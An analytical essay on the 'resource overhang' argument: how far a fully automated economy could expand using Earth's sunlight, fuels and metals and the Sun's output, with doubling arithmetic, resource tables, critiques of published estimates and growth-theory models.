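# Resource overhang: how far an AI-driven economy could expand into the resources of Earth and the solar system

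## What a resource overhang is

A resource overhang is a supply of energy and materials that industry could use but does not yet, large enough for production to grow many times over before the supply runs short. The Earth receives nearly ten thousand times as much power in sunlight as all of human industry consumes, and the Sun emits about two billion times as much as the Earth receives. Industry has never mined most of the iron, copper, aluminium and silicon within reach. For a long time these quantities had little practical importance because industry ran short of workers well before it could run short of sunlight, but the prospect of machines that can do all human work has changed that.

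The claim in its current form comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper by MacAskill and Moorhouse that the research organisation Forethought published in March 2025. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers would speed up technological progress, and that the new technology would set off an industrial explosion, meaning rapid, sustained growth of physical production once machines can build more machines without human labour. They write that this growth could continue "up to a very high plateau" because society has a "huge overhang of resources and unused energy". The plateau is the level at which physical output stops growing, or nearly so, because it has reached some limit.

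Two figures support the claim. Capturing the sunlight that falls on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would multiply the world's energy supply by 100, and solar farms in space could multiply it by more than a billion. The second figure assumes that collectors intercept a thousandth of the Sun's output and turn a tenth of that into useful work, and the arithmetic is sound. The first figure is less rigorous. The footnoted calculation ignores losses in the panels and uses 500 watts of sunlight per square metre, whereas the Earth's surface averages a little under 200 over day, night and season. There is enough sunlight for a hundredfold increase, but with panels that convert a fifth of the light, collecting it would mean covering about a seventh of the ocean, a far bigger undertaking than covering 2%.

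Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, had already made this argument in a 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. He calculated that harvesting 5 or 10% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would give every living person about a million watts. A human brain runs on 20 watts and a human body on 100, so if machines were as energy-efficient as biology, that power could run the equivalent of 50,000 brains or 10,000 human-sized robots for each person. He saw waste heat as the limit on Earth, because nearly all the energy used eventually turns into heat that the planet must radiate to space.

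### Why labour has held growth back

Roots of Progress, a newsletter on the history of technology, points out that land was the scarce input before the Industrial Revolution, and that Malthus wrote his warnings about population at the very end of that era. Since then the scarce input has been labour, because it is harder to add workers than machines. A lathe needs a machinist, so a workshop that buys a second lathe for the same machinist gets little extra work done. Economists call machines and labour complements because adding more of one without the other soon yields little extra output.

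In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, argues that the rate of investment in today's economy is low because "you cannot manufacture new workers". People consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the remainder replaces worn-out equipment. If people saved more, the extra investment would build factories that nobody could staff.

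Full automation, in which AI and robots can do all the mental and physical work that production needs, would remove the obstacle because factories can make robots and computer chips just as they make other equipment. An automated economy could mine the ore, make the parts, assemble the robots, and build the power plants and the next factories, and each round of construction would increase the capacity for the next. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its publisher calls rough, describes an array of factories that make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and that reproduce only as a group, so no single robot would need to copy itself.

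According to the same note, how far physical output can grow depends heavily on whether AI replaces workers or only helps them. If AI directed human labourers so well that ordinary workers and firms came close to the best ones, and if office workers moved into manual jobs, physical output might rise about tenfold. Growth would then stop, because people can only work so efficiently. The tenfold figure is the product of three rough guesses, but there would be a ceiling whatever the exact number.

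Economists who doubt that growth will speed up much tend to focus on the tasks that machines cannot yet do. Jones and Tonetti call these "weak links" because they depend on human labour, which improves slowly, and so hold back output even when machines do most tasks and improve quickly. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that growth accelerates only after the vast majority of tasks have been automated. Binder replies that displaced workers can move to the tasks that remain. If people must still do one task in twenty, production can grow twentyfold before it runs out of workers, and he expects machines to be able to do the last tasks by then. However, twentyfold growth is a little over four doublings, and industry would need about thirteen to use as much energy as the Earth receives in sunlight. Moving workers therefore covers about the first third of those doublings, and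 the rest depend on his forecast about the last tasks.

All of this concerns physical output, such as tonnes of steel or numbers of houses. Gross domestic product (GDP) can change quite differently. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite American farming, which has become much more productive while shrinking to less than 1% of GDP. An industrial explosion could likewise make manufactured goods so cheap that they made up only a small share of GDP.

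### Units, stocks and flows

Power is the rate at which something uses energy. A watt is one joule per second, and a terawatt is a trillion watts. National and world energy totals are usually given in exajoules, each a billion billion joules. A steady draw of one terawatt uses about 32 exajoules in a year. According to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy in 2025*, the world's energy supply passed 600 exajoules for the first time in 2025. That is an average of roughly 20 terawatts.

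That total is primary energy, meaning energy as taken from nature, before losses in converting it to electricity, motion or heat. Fossil fuels provide 86% of primary energy, and Carbon Brief notes that about two-thirds of their energy is lost in combustion. An economy running on solar electricity could therefore do today's work with perhaps half the energy, so comparisons based on primary energy understate the room for growth by about one doubling.

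Headroom (H) is the most of a resource that industry could use, divided by what it uses now. For the sunlight that Earth intercepts, H is close to 9,000, or about four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). For the Sun's whole output, H is about 20 trillion.

A resource may be a stock or a flow. Coal, metal ore and deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen in seawater that could fuel fusion reactors) are stocks, fixed quantities that industry depletes as it uses them. Sunlight is a flow. Using it this year does not reduce next year's supply, but nobody can use it faster than it arrives. An economy that runs on sunlight can therefore stay at a constant size for as long as the Sun shines, while one that runs on a stock of fuel must eventually find another source or shrink. Metals fall somewhere between the two, because a later user can melt down the copper in a cable and use it again. They limit how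 much equipment can exist at one time more than how long it can run.

Each resource has its own headroom, and plentiful sunlight does not help an economy that cannot collect it. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the solar plants in their 2% example would contain 20 billion tonnes of copper, about three times the total in known reserves, known resources and estimated undiscovered deposits. They expect miners to turn to poorer rock and engineers to find substitutes. The plateau therefore depends on the tightest limit that nobody can engineer a way around.

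### The arithmetic of doubling

A quantity that increases by the same percentage every year grows exponentially, and its doubling time is constant. At a continuous growth rate g, the doubling time is ln(2)/g, or about 0.69/g, so a quantity growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years. Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy* reports that world energy use has risen sixfold since the first annual statistical review of it some 75 years ago. That averages 2.4% a year, or one doubling every 29 years.

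If use starts at one unit and grows at rate g, it reaches e^(gt) units after t years. Setting this equal to H gives the time until growth meets the limit:

t = ln(H) / g

Expressed in doublings, the same result is log2(H), the number of times one must double 1 to reach H. Both expressions contain the logarithm of the headroom, which grows very slowly as the headroom increases. Making a resource ten times larger adds only log2(10), or about 3.3, doublings, whether the original headroom was ten or a billion.

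| Headroom | Doublings to the limit | Years at 2% a year | Years at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 115 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 230 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 345 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 461 | 13.3 |
| 1 billion | 29.9 | 1,036 | 29.9 |

The last column is there because one doubling a year is roughly what Binder estimates for a fully automated economy.

For a stock, the formula is slightly different because the limit applies to the total that industry has extracted, not to the current rate of use. The physicist Albert Bartlett derived it in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (1978). In the notation used here, it is t = (1/g) ln(gR/r + 1), where R is the size of the stock and r is the present yearly use. A deposit that would last 1,000 years at today's rate of use lasts 152 years if use grows by 2% a year, and less than ten years if use doubles every year.

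Bartlett also illustrated this with bacteria that divide once a minute. They are put into a bottle at 11:00 and fill it at noon. At 11:55 the bottle is still 97% empty. At 11:59 the bacteria find three more bottles, which quadruples their space, but those are full by 12:02. If the first bottle represents the sunlight that reaches the Earth, human industry is now at about 11:47. The Sun's total output is equivalent to about two billion more bottles, which the bacteria would fill by 12:31.

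Forethought expects growth to accelerate because robot makers would learn from experience, and once robots become twice as easy to make, their number doubles twice as fast. Forethought guesses that this would happen after every one to five doublings. If it takes three, the figure for the economy as a whole, then the first three doublings take three times the initial doubling time, the next three take half as long, and the three after that take a quarter as long. Thirteen doublings would take 5.7 initial doubling times, and the total would never exceed six, however many doublings there were. The acceleration would stop once machines copied themselves as fast as physics permits.

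Near a limit, the error is in the opposite direction, and ln(H)/g gives too early a date. Growth slows as the best sites fill up and ores get poorer, so output follows an S-shaped curve. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already in use. Output then reaches nine-tenths of the ceiling about three doubling times after the date ln(H)/g gives for reaching the full ceiling. This correction is modest when the headroom is large.

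The formula's weakness is its inputs. *Kardashev's Conundrum*, a 2026 paper on the energy use of civilisations, illustrates this with the Kardashev scale. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to rank civilisations by the power they use. In the usual modern version of his scale, Type I corresponds roughly to the sunlight reaching a planet, Type II to the output of a star and Type III to that of a galaxy. Humanity stands at about 0.73 on the decimal form that Carl Sagan suggested.

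Kardashev assumed growth of 1% a year and put Type II about 3,200 years away; at one doubling a year, the same calculation gives 47 years. As *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) observes, exponential growth eventually crosses any finite threshold, so the date simply reflects the assumed growth rate. The same caution applies to *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026), which dates a series of limits, up to the Sun's full output, by when energy demand would equal supply.

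### Three separate questions

H determines how large the economy could eventually become, and geologists and astronomers can measure much of it. g determines how fast industry would approach that limit. The evidence for g comes from factories, growth models and the breeding rates of insects, and it leaves much more room for dispute. Errors in H and g have very different effects on timing. If H is ten times smaller than estimated, the economy reaches its limit 3.3 doublings sooner. If g is ten times smaller, reaching the limit takes ten times as long. A tenfold error in H also changes the economy's final size tenfold, while an error in g doesn't affect it.

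The formula does not include whether anyone would choose to go that far. MacAskill and Moorhouse say only that growth "could" continue, and Shulman's largest totals, in his 80,000 Hours interview, depend on people building more machines until it is no longer profitable. Binder thinks restraint would be hard to sustain, since any country that allowed the robots would soon be vastly richer than those that refused. He may well be right, but that is a judgement about rivalry between states, and it can't be settled by measuring how much sunlight is unused.

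## How much energy and material is unused

Nearly all the energy that reaches the Earth's surface is sunlight, and deuterium in seawater makes up nearly all the fuel. Other natural flows are small. About 47 terawatts of heat rise from the planet's interior, and the tides dissipate less than 4. The table below compares the main sources with the 633 exajoules (EJ) the world now uses each year. Most of the totals come from *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, which takes its fuel figures from the International Energy Agency and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The estimate for panels on land comes from Binder.

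| Source | Kind | Size | Compared with present use | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present use | – | 633 EJ a year (20 TW) | 1 | 0 |
| Electricity from solar panels on all land | Flow | 190,000 EJ a year (6,000 TW) | 300 times | 8.2 |
| Sunlight that Earth intercepts | Flow | 5.5 million EJ a year (173,000 TW) | 8,600 times | 13.1 |
| The Sun's whole output | Flow | 12 million billion EJ a year | 19 trillion times | 44.1 |
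| Uranium, in today's reactors | Stock | 5,620 EJ | 9 years' worth | 2.8 |
| Natural gas | Stock | 27,400 EJ | 43 years' worth | 5.0 |
| Oil | Stock | 33,400 EJ | 53 years' worth | 5.2 |
| Coal | Stock | 578,000 EJ | 910 years' worth | 9.3 |
| Deuterium in the oceans | Stock | 15.8 trillion EJ | 25 billion years' worth | 34.0 |

For the fuels, the last column assumes that each one powers the whole world alone and that demand doubles every year. Slower growth allows fewer doublings before the fuel runs out, because industry spends longer at each level of demand. If demand grew by 2% a year, coal would last for 4.3 doublings instead of 9.3.

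Coal, oil, gas and uranium together hold about as much energy as the Earth intercepts from the Sun in six weeks. Coal makes up nine-tenths of that, but the coal estimate is uncertain because it counts 20.8 trillion tonnes of resources, of which only about 1 trillion are reserves. Uranium's share is low because ordinary reactors split less than 1% of the atoms in natural uranium. Breeder reactors, which turn most of the rest into fuel, could raise uranium's total about a hundredfold. Deuterium holds 25 million times as much energy as the other four fuels combined, yet the ocean's entire supply equals less than twelve hours of the Sun's total output.

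The word "unused" needs some care when it describes sunlight. Clamons, in *The Sunlight Budget of Earth*, estimates that the world's solar panels absorb about 1.2 terawatts of light and deliver 0.24 as electricity, which is one part in 700,000 of what the planet intercepts. Human-managed plants absorb about 22 terawatts, wild land plants about 120, and ocean plankton about as much again. Panels and plants together take roughly half a percent of the light that the surface absorbs. (His total for sunlight reaching the Earth, 122,400 terawatts, is too low. The average of 340 watts per square metre that he also gives implies 173,000.)

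Jonathan Burbaum, who reviewed the article, objected that the remaining light already helps people by driving the weather that waters their crops. Clamons concedes that sunlight is still useful after it has turned into heat. He expects solar farms and agriculture to compete with wildlife for land, water and fertiliser, but does not think light itself will run short.

### Testing the 2% claim

MacAskill and Moorhouse's 2% claim depends on where you measure the light and what you count as energy. The hundredfold increase they describe means 2,000 terawatts. Sunlight averages 340 watts per square metre above the atmosphere and about 190 at the surface. The ocean covers 361 million square kilometres, so 2% of it is 7.2 million square kilometres, slightly less than the area of Australia.

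| What counts as energy | Watts per square metre | 2% of the ocean multiplies supply by | Share of ocean for a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, at the 500 watts that MacAskill and Moorhouse assume | 500 | 180 | 1.1% |
| Light above the atmosphere | 340 | 122 | 1.6% |
| Light at the surface | 190 | 68 | 2.9% |
| Electricity from panels of 20% efficiency | 38 | 14 | 15% |
| Electricity from panels of 25% efficiency | 48 | 17 | 12% |
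| The same, if electricity does the work of twice as much primary energy | 95 | 34 | 6% |

For the ocean, the claim is true if "sunlight" means the light above the atmosphere, and close to true for the light that reaches the water. It is false for usable energy. One unit of electricity can replace at most two units of primary energy, and fewer in steelmaking or synthetic fuel production, where electricity has no such advantage over burning coal or oil. Even if every unit replaced two, the panels would cover an area about the size of North America.

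Deserts would supply less energy than the ocean, which is far larger and is the only case MacAskill and Moorhouse calculated. Deserts cover at most a third of the land, or about 50 million square kilometres. If they receive 250 watts of sunlight per square metre, a generous assumption, 2% of their area would collect 250 terawatts of light, about twelve times present energy use. Producing 2,000 terawatts of electricity would take between two-thirds and four-fifths of all the desert on Earth.

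Shulman's estimate is larger. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he gave a figure of 5 or 10% of sunlight, which comes to 8,700 to 17,000 terawatts, or 430 to 860 times present use. Panels of 20 to 25% efficiency would have to cover between a third and nine-tenths of the planet to deliver that much. Shulman assumed very efficient panels, and cells of 40% efficiency, close to the best that laboratories have made, would have to cover between a fifth and a half. A large share of the panels would have to float at sea. Shulman remarks that most of the Earth's natural resources lie in international waters.

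Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, gives the highest estimate, that energy supply could grow about 3,000-fold with solar power on Earth and a further billionfold in space. Three thousand times today's primary energy is 60,000 terawatts, more than three-fifths of all the sunlight that reaches the surface. Even if panels covered the entire globe, they would need to be over 60% efficient to supply that much, and no existing panel comes near that. The estimate is more plausible if it refers to today's electricity supply, which is about 3.6 terawatts. Three thousand times that is 11,000 terawatts, which ordinary panels could supply if they covered all of the land and about a third of the ocean.

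Solar power on Earth could therefore plausibly supply a few hundred to perhaps a thousand times present energy use, or eight to ten doublings. Waste heat may stop growth before energy use reaches that level.

### What reserves measure

Unlike the supply of sunlight, the published totals for metals depend on how hard people have looked for ore and on what they could sell.

Reserves include only known deposits that are profitable to mine at today's prices with today's methods. Drilling is expensive, so a mining company has little reason to confirm more ore than it will dig in the next few decades. In 1972 the world's known copper reserves were 308 million tonnes. Miners have since extracted about twice that amount, and reserves are now 980 million tonnes. If the copper price fell, reserves would shrink even though the amount of copper in the ground had not changed.

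Resources include reserves, deposits that might become profitable to mine later and, in some counts, deposits that geologists expect but have not found. The US Geological Survey has estimated that there are 2.1 billion tonnes of copper in identified deposits and 3.5 billion in undiscovered ones, a total of 5.6 billion. MacAskill and Moorhouse get 6.58 billion because they add reserves, which the identified deposits already include.

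They also consider the whole continental crust, not just ore. It is about 0.006% copper, and they write that miners would need to reach 15% of this metal to build their hundredfold solar supply. Two arithmetic errors make that figure ten thousand times too high, and the correct share is about 0.0015%. Neither percentage is very informative, because nearly all of that copper is scattered through ordinary rock that would be too expensive to mine.

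### Materials for a very large solar build-out

Binder has calculated which elements a much larger solar supply would need. His design is deliberately light, with thin solar cells made of perovskite, a class of crystal that absorbs light in a layer less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Iron-air batteries supply power at night. Each component needs to last only a year, because an economy that doubles every few months would soon outgrow older equipment.

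The table gives the mass of each element in millions of tonnes at four levels of average output. The lowest, 18 terawatts, is roughly today's energy use. The highest, 6,000 terawatts (6 petawatts, or PW), would take all the land. The last column is reserves divided by the amount needed per terawatt.

| Element | 18 TW | 100 TW | 1 PW | 6 PW | Reserves | Reserves run out at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
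| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18.3 | 0.19 at most | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 90.8 | 541 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 73.9 | 6.0 | 490 TW |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 25.9 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 15.9 | 88.4 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,100 TW |
| Lead | 1.1 | 6.1 | 60.6 | 361 | 95 | 1,600 TW |
| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | 3,200 TW |
| Zinc | 0.38 | 2.1 | 21.0 | 125 | 240 | 11,000 TW |

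Caesium and iodine would run out first, at about three times present energy use. Seawater holds at least 90 billion tonnes of iodine, which industry could extract at a higher price. Caesium would be harder to supply, but only the perovskite layer needs it, and Binder thinks other designs could do without it. Tin would run out at about 25 times present use, nickel soon after, and copper at 55 times. The 1.5 billion tonnes of copper resources that Binder lists would last only until panels supplied about 1,700 terawatts and covered a little over a quarter of the land. His claim that copper would limit expansion only once panels covered most of the land is true if one counts every undiscovered deposit.

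The amount of copper needed for solar power varies greatly with design. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 5.5 tonnes per megawatt, a figure for existing solar plants, while Binder's system needs 0.88. The real gap is wider, because engineers rate existing plants by their output in full sun, while Binder uses average output, which is perhaps a fifth of that. For the same energy, his design, which nobody has built at scale, would use roughly a thirtieth of the copper.

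Equipment that lasts a year also has to be recycled every year. At 1 petawatt the system would contain 884 million tonnes of copper. If recyclers lost 5% of it each year, replacing the loss would take 44 million tonnes a year, nearly twice what the world's copper mines now produce. Builders could switch to longer-lived equipment once growth slowed, though each panel would need more material.

A more serious limitation is that the table covers only the power supply. The factories, vehicles, buildings and robots that use the power also need metal, and they hold most of the metal in use today. By Binder's estimate, people have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper, and nearly all of it is still in service. His 18-terawatt solar power system would need 16 million tonnes. If the economy kept its present proportions, the 5.6 billion tonnes left in known and expected deposits would allow it to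 grow eightfold, which is three doublings. Sunlight allows eight or more doublings. To grow past the third, the economy would have to use far less copper per unit of output.

### Oil and the second doubling

Fuels pose a different problem because burning uses them up. Binder estimates that about a third of the 1.57 trillion barrels of oil extracted so far, some 500 billion barrels, went into creating today's capital stock (steel, cement, machinery and buildings). The rest went to driving, heating and other daily uses. About 1.5 trillion recoverable barrels remain. Building an economy four times as large in the same way would require three more capital stocks of today's size, which at 500 billion barrels each would use all the remaining oil. Daily use during construction would exhaust it sooner. Including that use, Binder estimates that a single doubling would take 700 billion to 1 trillion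 barrels.

Natural gas would support more growth. People have used only about 16% of the recoverable total, and on the same reasoning it would begin to run short when the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal has no comparable geological limit, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

Binder's oil estimate may be too low. The International Energy Agency counts 6.16 trillion barrels of remaining resources, four times Binder's figure, presumably because it includes more of the heavy oil and oil shale that are expensive to extract. If building each copy of today's capital stock takes 500 billion barrels, that would be enough for an economy thirteen times today's size, provided none of the oil went to daily use. The extra oil would allow the economy to double less than two more times. Companies can also make liquid fuel from coal or gas, as some already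 do. Even so, oil could not fuel much of the growth that sunlight allows, and Binder concludes that the economy would have to switch to electricity early on, although relying on solar power and storage would slow its growth for a time.

### The case for scarcity

Pessimists about metals argue mainly that poorer ores cost more to mine. In 1900 copper miners dug ore that was about 2% copper. Today's ore averages 0.5%, so miners now process about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal. Halving the grade roughly doubles the cost of mining, because miners must process twice as much rock. In Chilean mines the grade fell by a quarter between 2003 and 2013 while energy use rose by 46%. Binder estimates that in an economy ten times larger, copper mines would need 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne of metal, though he finds that poorer ores would slow overall growth only slightly.

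The trend could also break. In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner argued that scarce metals occur in two forms. A small part sits in separate mineral grains, which miners can crush free and float off. The rest replaces individual atoms inside common silicate rock, and miners would have to break the rock down chemically to extract it. For copper, the boundary seems to be at a concentration of about 0.1%, below which the energy needed per tonne of metal may jump by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

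Cheap solar energy would solve only part of this problem, although it is the usual answer. Producing a kilogram of copper now takes very roughly 50 megajoules. If it took 100 to 1,000 times as much, today's copper output would consume between a fifth and nearly twice the world's present energy supply. A hundredfold increase in the energy supply would meet this demand if copper use stayed where it is. If copper use also grew a hundredfold, it would take the same large share of the energy supply as before.

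Gold is rarer still. Average rock contains about four parts per billion, so matching the output of today's gold mines from ordinary rock would require processing about 800 billion tonnes a year, more than 150 times what copper mines handle. By one rough estimate, replacing current gold and silver production this way would cost more than the output of the whole world economy. But most gold goes into jewellery and vaults, and electronics firms could buy what they need from existing stocks for a long time. Silver matters more, because industry uses over half of what miners produce and conventional solar cells have silver contacts.

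Several other metals are produced only as by-products. Miners get most of their cobalt from copper and nickel ores, and cannot raise its output independently. Dysprosium, which keeps powerful magnets working at high temperature, occurs in fixed proportion to other rare earths, so producing more of it would mean processing 50 to 100 times its mass in material that might not sell. The world produces 7 or 8 tonnes of iridium a year. One common type of electrolyser, a machine that splits water to make hydrogen, needs about 400 kilograms of iridium per gigawatt, so a year's entire supply would equip fewer than 20 gigawatts.

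Engineers can replace many of these materials, usually with some loss of performance. Aluminium, the obvious alternative to copper, conducts 61% as well for the same thickness but has a third of the density. An equivalent aluminium cable is therefore thicker but weighs half as much, which is why most overhead power lines already use the metal. Motors wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times larger. Aluminium makes up 8% of the crust, and smelting it takes about 15 megawatt-hours a tonne. Replacing rare-earth magnets involves a greater loss, since the common ferrite type stores about a tenth as much magnetic energy. Research does not always produce an alternative, and manufacturers still make titanium by an old, energy-intensive process because every attempt to replace it has failed.

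The pessimists' evidence is strong for copper and the minor metals, but it hardly applies to the materials that make up most of industry's tonnage. Iron, aluminium and silicon are so common in the crust that they have no boundary of the kind Skinner described, and the worst iron ore in use is still about half as rich as the best. Scarcity of copper and the minor metals would push designers towards heavier motors and weaker magnets well before it stopped them from building.

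### The record of failed forecasts

Optimists reply that people have predicted exhaustion for two centuries and have been wrong. Landau-Taylor (2024) reviews these predictions in *The Limits to Growth Are Interplanetary*. In 1798 Malthus expected famine to hold population down, but the population is now eight times as large. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that Britain's industry would outgrow its coal. Standard Oil was founded five years later, and by 2023 coal supplied 26% of the world's power. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study based on computer simulations, included calculations in which copper ran out in 1993 and aluminium in 2003.

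Landau-Taylor attributes these failures to prospectors who kept finding new deposits and engineers who kept finding ways to extract resources from rock that had been worthless. Hydraulic fracturing, which releases oil from shale, accounted for two-thirds of American oil output by 2022. In the early 1900s, metalworkers reprocessed the slag heaps of Roman lead mines to recover metal the Romans could not extract.

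MacAskill and Moorhouse add that it is hard to find any case in which people used up all the available reserves of a rare and valuable mineral. Cryolite, which aluminium smelters once depended on, comes close. The only large natural deposit was in Greenland, and miners had exhausted it by 1987. Smelters had switched to a synthetic version by then, so the case is evidence both that a valuable mineral can run out and that a substitute can limit the effects.

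This history is good evidence against treating reserves as a fixed stock, which was the mistake in the copper and aluminium dates, but it is weaker evidence about growth on the scale of an industrial explosion. Twelve thousand years ago, perhaps 10 million people lived on a few hundred watts each of food and firewood. Human energy use has since grown by about four orders of magnitude. World oil output has grown by nearly five, from about half a million barrels in 1860 to 36 billion a year. Reaching the limit of the Earth's sunlight would take almost four more orders of magnitude, and reaching the Sun's full output would take thirteen. Success over four or five orders of magnitude is encouraging about the next one or two, but it cannot support much confidence about ten more.

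Industry escaped the earlier limits by moving from wood to coal and then to oil and gas, each time finding a larger supply than the one it had begun to strain. The table of energy sources has two larger supplies left, sunlight and deuterium, and no larger source is known on Earth. Landau-Taylor agrees that continued exponential growth would use up fossil fuels, however large the deposits turn out to be, and he bases his case for long-run abundance on other sources of power. But he is too quick to say that fission with present technology is enough by itself. Today's reactors would use up all the uranium in the table in nine years if they had to power the world, so his argument needs breeder reactors or uranium from seawater.

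Past substitutions were also slow. Oil overtook coal about a century after Jevons wrote, whereas a fully automated economy might double every year. Automated research might find substitutes much faster than people did, but historical cases can't show whether it would keep up with that growth.

### Amounts and rates

Any inventory of resources depends on what people know when they make it. Jevons could not have listed uranium as a fuel in 1865, because radioactivity was not discovered until 1896. The deuterium figure, by contrast, overstates the usable supply, since it counts 25 billion years of a fuel that no power station can yet use. Counting metal elsewhere in the solar system raises a similar problem. The Earth makes up only about 0.2% of the matter orbiting the Sun, but the rest is useful only to an industry that can reach it.

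Total reserves also don't measure how fast a material can be mined. The world has 980 million tonnes of copper in reserves and mines about 23 million a year. Building Binder's 1-petawatt system over ten years would take 88 million tonnes a year, nearly four times current production, not counting the copper needed for factories, robots and vehicles.

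## What growth theory says about fixed resources

A copper mine's yearly output depends on the equipment at work there as well as on the deposit, and an automated economy could make more of that equipment. Growth theory studies this feedback, in which output becomes equipment and equipment raises output. Economists count machines, buildings, robots and computers together as capital (K). In any economy, capital grows at the rate

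g = sY/K − d

where Y is yearly output, s is the share of output that people invest, and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. In Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, investment is 20% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year, and capital is worth 2.5 years of output. These figures give growth of 3% a year.

If people invested much more today, Y/K would fall, because the new machines would have too few workers. If machines could do all the work, twice as many machines would produce twice as much, and Y/K would stay at a constant value, A. Growth would then be

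g = sA − d

for as long as nothing else ran short. As Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If technology also raises A, growth accelerates, so that robots might double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) assumes that enough computing power to replace a worker would cost about $15,000, and finds that an economy investing a fifth of its output would grow by 30% a year. This implies that A is about 1.5, nearly four times today's ratio of output to capital. The estimate is rough because it leaves out the cost of robot bodies, and if matching a brain takes ten times as much computing, growth falls well short of 30% at the same prices. But 1.5 is a convenient value for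 an example. If people invest half of output and 6% of capital wears out each year, the economy grows at a continuous rate of 69% a year, which doubles it every year.

### Adding a resource in fixed supply

Suppose production also needs a resource W, such as land, whose supply nobody can increase. The simplest way to include it is the Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = A K^α W^(1−α)

In a competitive economy, the exponents equal the shares of income that go to capital and to the resource. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources below 5%, so capital's exponent, α, is about 0.95. Doubling capital then raises output by 93%, and output per unit of capital, Y/K, falls by 3.4%. Without new technology, Y/K keeps falling until investment only replaces worn-out machines, and growth fades to zero.

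In the example, however, this takes 73 doublings. By then capital would have grown by 22 orders of magnitude, but the Sun's whole output is only 13 orders of magnitude above present energy use. After 13 doublings the economy would still be growing by 42% a year. A fixed resource therefore slows growth only mildly in a Cobb-Douglas function, because enough machines can make up for any shortage of land or energy. Such substitution is plausible when the shortage is small, but machines cannot run on a trillionth of the energy they need, however many there are.

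Continuing technological progress prevents even this gradual slowdown. Growth then settles at the rate of technological progress divided by 1 − α, where α is capital's share. If technology improves by 1% a year, the economy grows by 20% a year when capital's share is 95%, compared with 1.5% at today's share of about a third.

How easily one input can replace another is called the elasticity of substitution (σ). It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when the relative price changes by 1%. Cobb-Douglas is the case in which σ equals one. When σ is below one, firms cannot do without either input, and the production function is

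Y = [(AK)^ρ + (ZW)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Z is the most output that a unit of the resource can support. Because ρ is negative, the term with K shrinks towards zero as capital grows, and output approaches ZW, a ceiling that more machines cannot raise.

If the resource now earns 5% of income, the ceiling is 20^(σ/(1−σ)) times present output. That is 3.6 times when σ is 0.3, 20 times when it is 0.5 and 8,000 times when it is 0.75, a range of about two to thirteen doublings. Trammell and Korinek note that estimates of σ for energy are well below one over short periods but considerably higher over longer ones, so nobody knows which value to use. The formula also assumes that industry already uses the entire supply of the resource, but it uses far less than all the available sunlight.

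### A two-stage example

An overhang means that W can grow along with K for a time. Suppose that every machine needs a fixed amount of power, that the supply is 1,000 times what industry now uses, and that connecting the last machine costs as much as connecting the first. As long as some of the supply is unused, the resource does not affect growth, which stays at sA − d, or 69% a year.

After ten doublings, industry uses the whole power supply, and additional machines would stand idle. Replacing worn-out machines takes only 4% of output, so people can consume nearly all the rest. Output can then grow only if engineers find ways to produce more with the same power. The table assumes gains of 2% a year from this and, for simplicity, counts them only in the second stage. It sets present output to 1.

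| Case | Growth in the fast stage | Length of the fast stage | Output when it ends | Output after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headroom of 1,000, A = 1.5 | 69% a year | 10 years | 1,000 | 2,200 |
| Headroom of 10,000 | 69% a year | 13 years | 10,000 | 21,000 |
| Headroom of 500 | 69% a year | 9 years | 500 | 1,100 |
| A = 0.75 | 31.5% a year | 22 years | 1,000 | 1,800 |

The growth rate, sA − d, does not depend on headroom, so the overhang mainly determines how long fast growth lasts, while the speed at which machines reproduce sets its rate. Growth may still slow before the supply runs out, because later sites may need more equipment per unit of output. If the last sites needed twice as much as the first, A would halve and growth would fall to 31.5% before industry reached the ceiling.

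In this economy, prices would give little warning of the ceiling. Nobody can charge much for a resource while plenty of it is free, so its share of income stays low until industry is using the whole supply, then rises sharply. Trammell and Korinek treat natural resources' low share of income today as a sign that a hard constraint is far off. They also cite the amount of unused sunlight, which is better evidence.

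### Automating production and automating research

Trammell and Korinek find that automating production raises growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, because the number of machines can then grow without more workers. The effect of automating research alone is less certain. New ideas make workers more productive, but production still depends on the number of workers, and ideas become harder to find as knowledge advances.

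The outcome depends on λ, which measures how much a larger research effort speeds up discovery, and β, which measures how quickly discovery gets harder. If people still do the production work, automated research can sustain growth by itself only if λ is at least as large as β. A study by Bloom and colleagues put λ/β at about a third for the American economy as a whole. At that value, automating research would raise long-run growth only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it.

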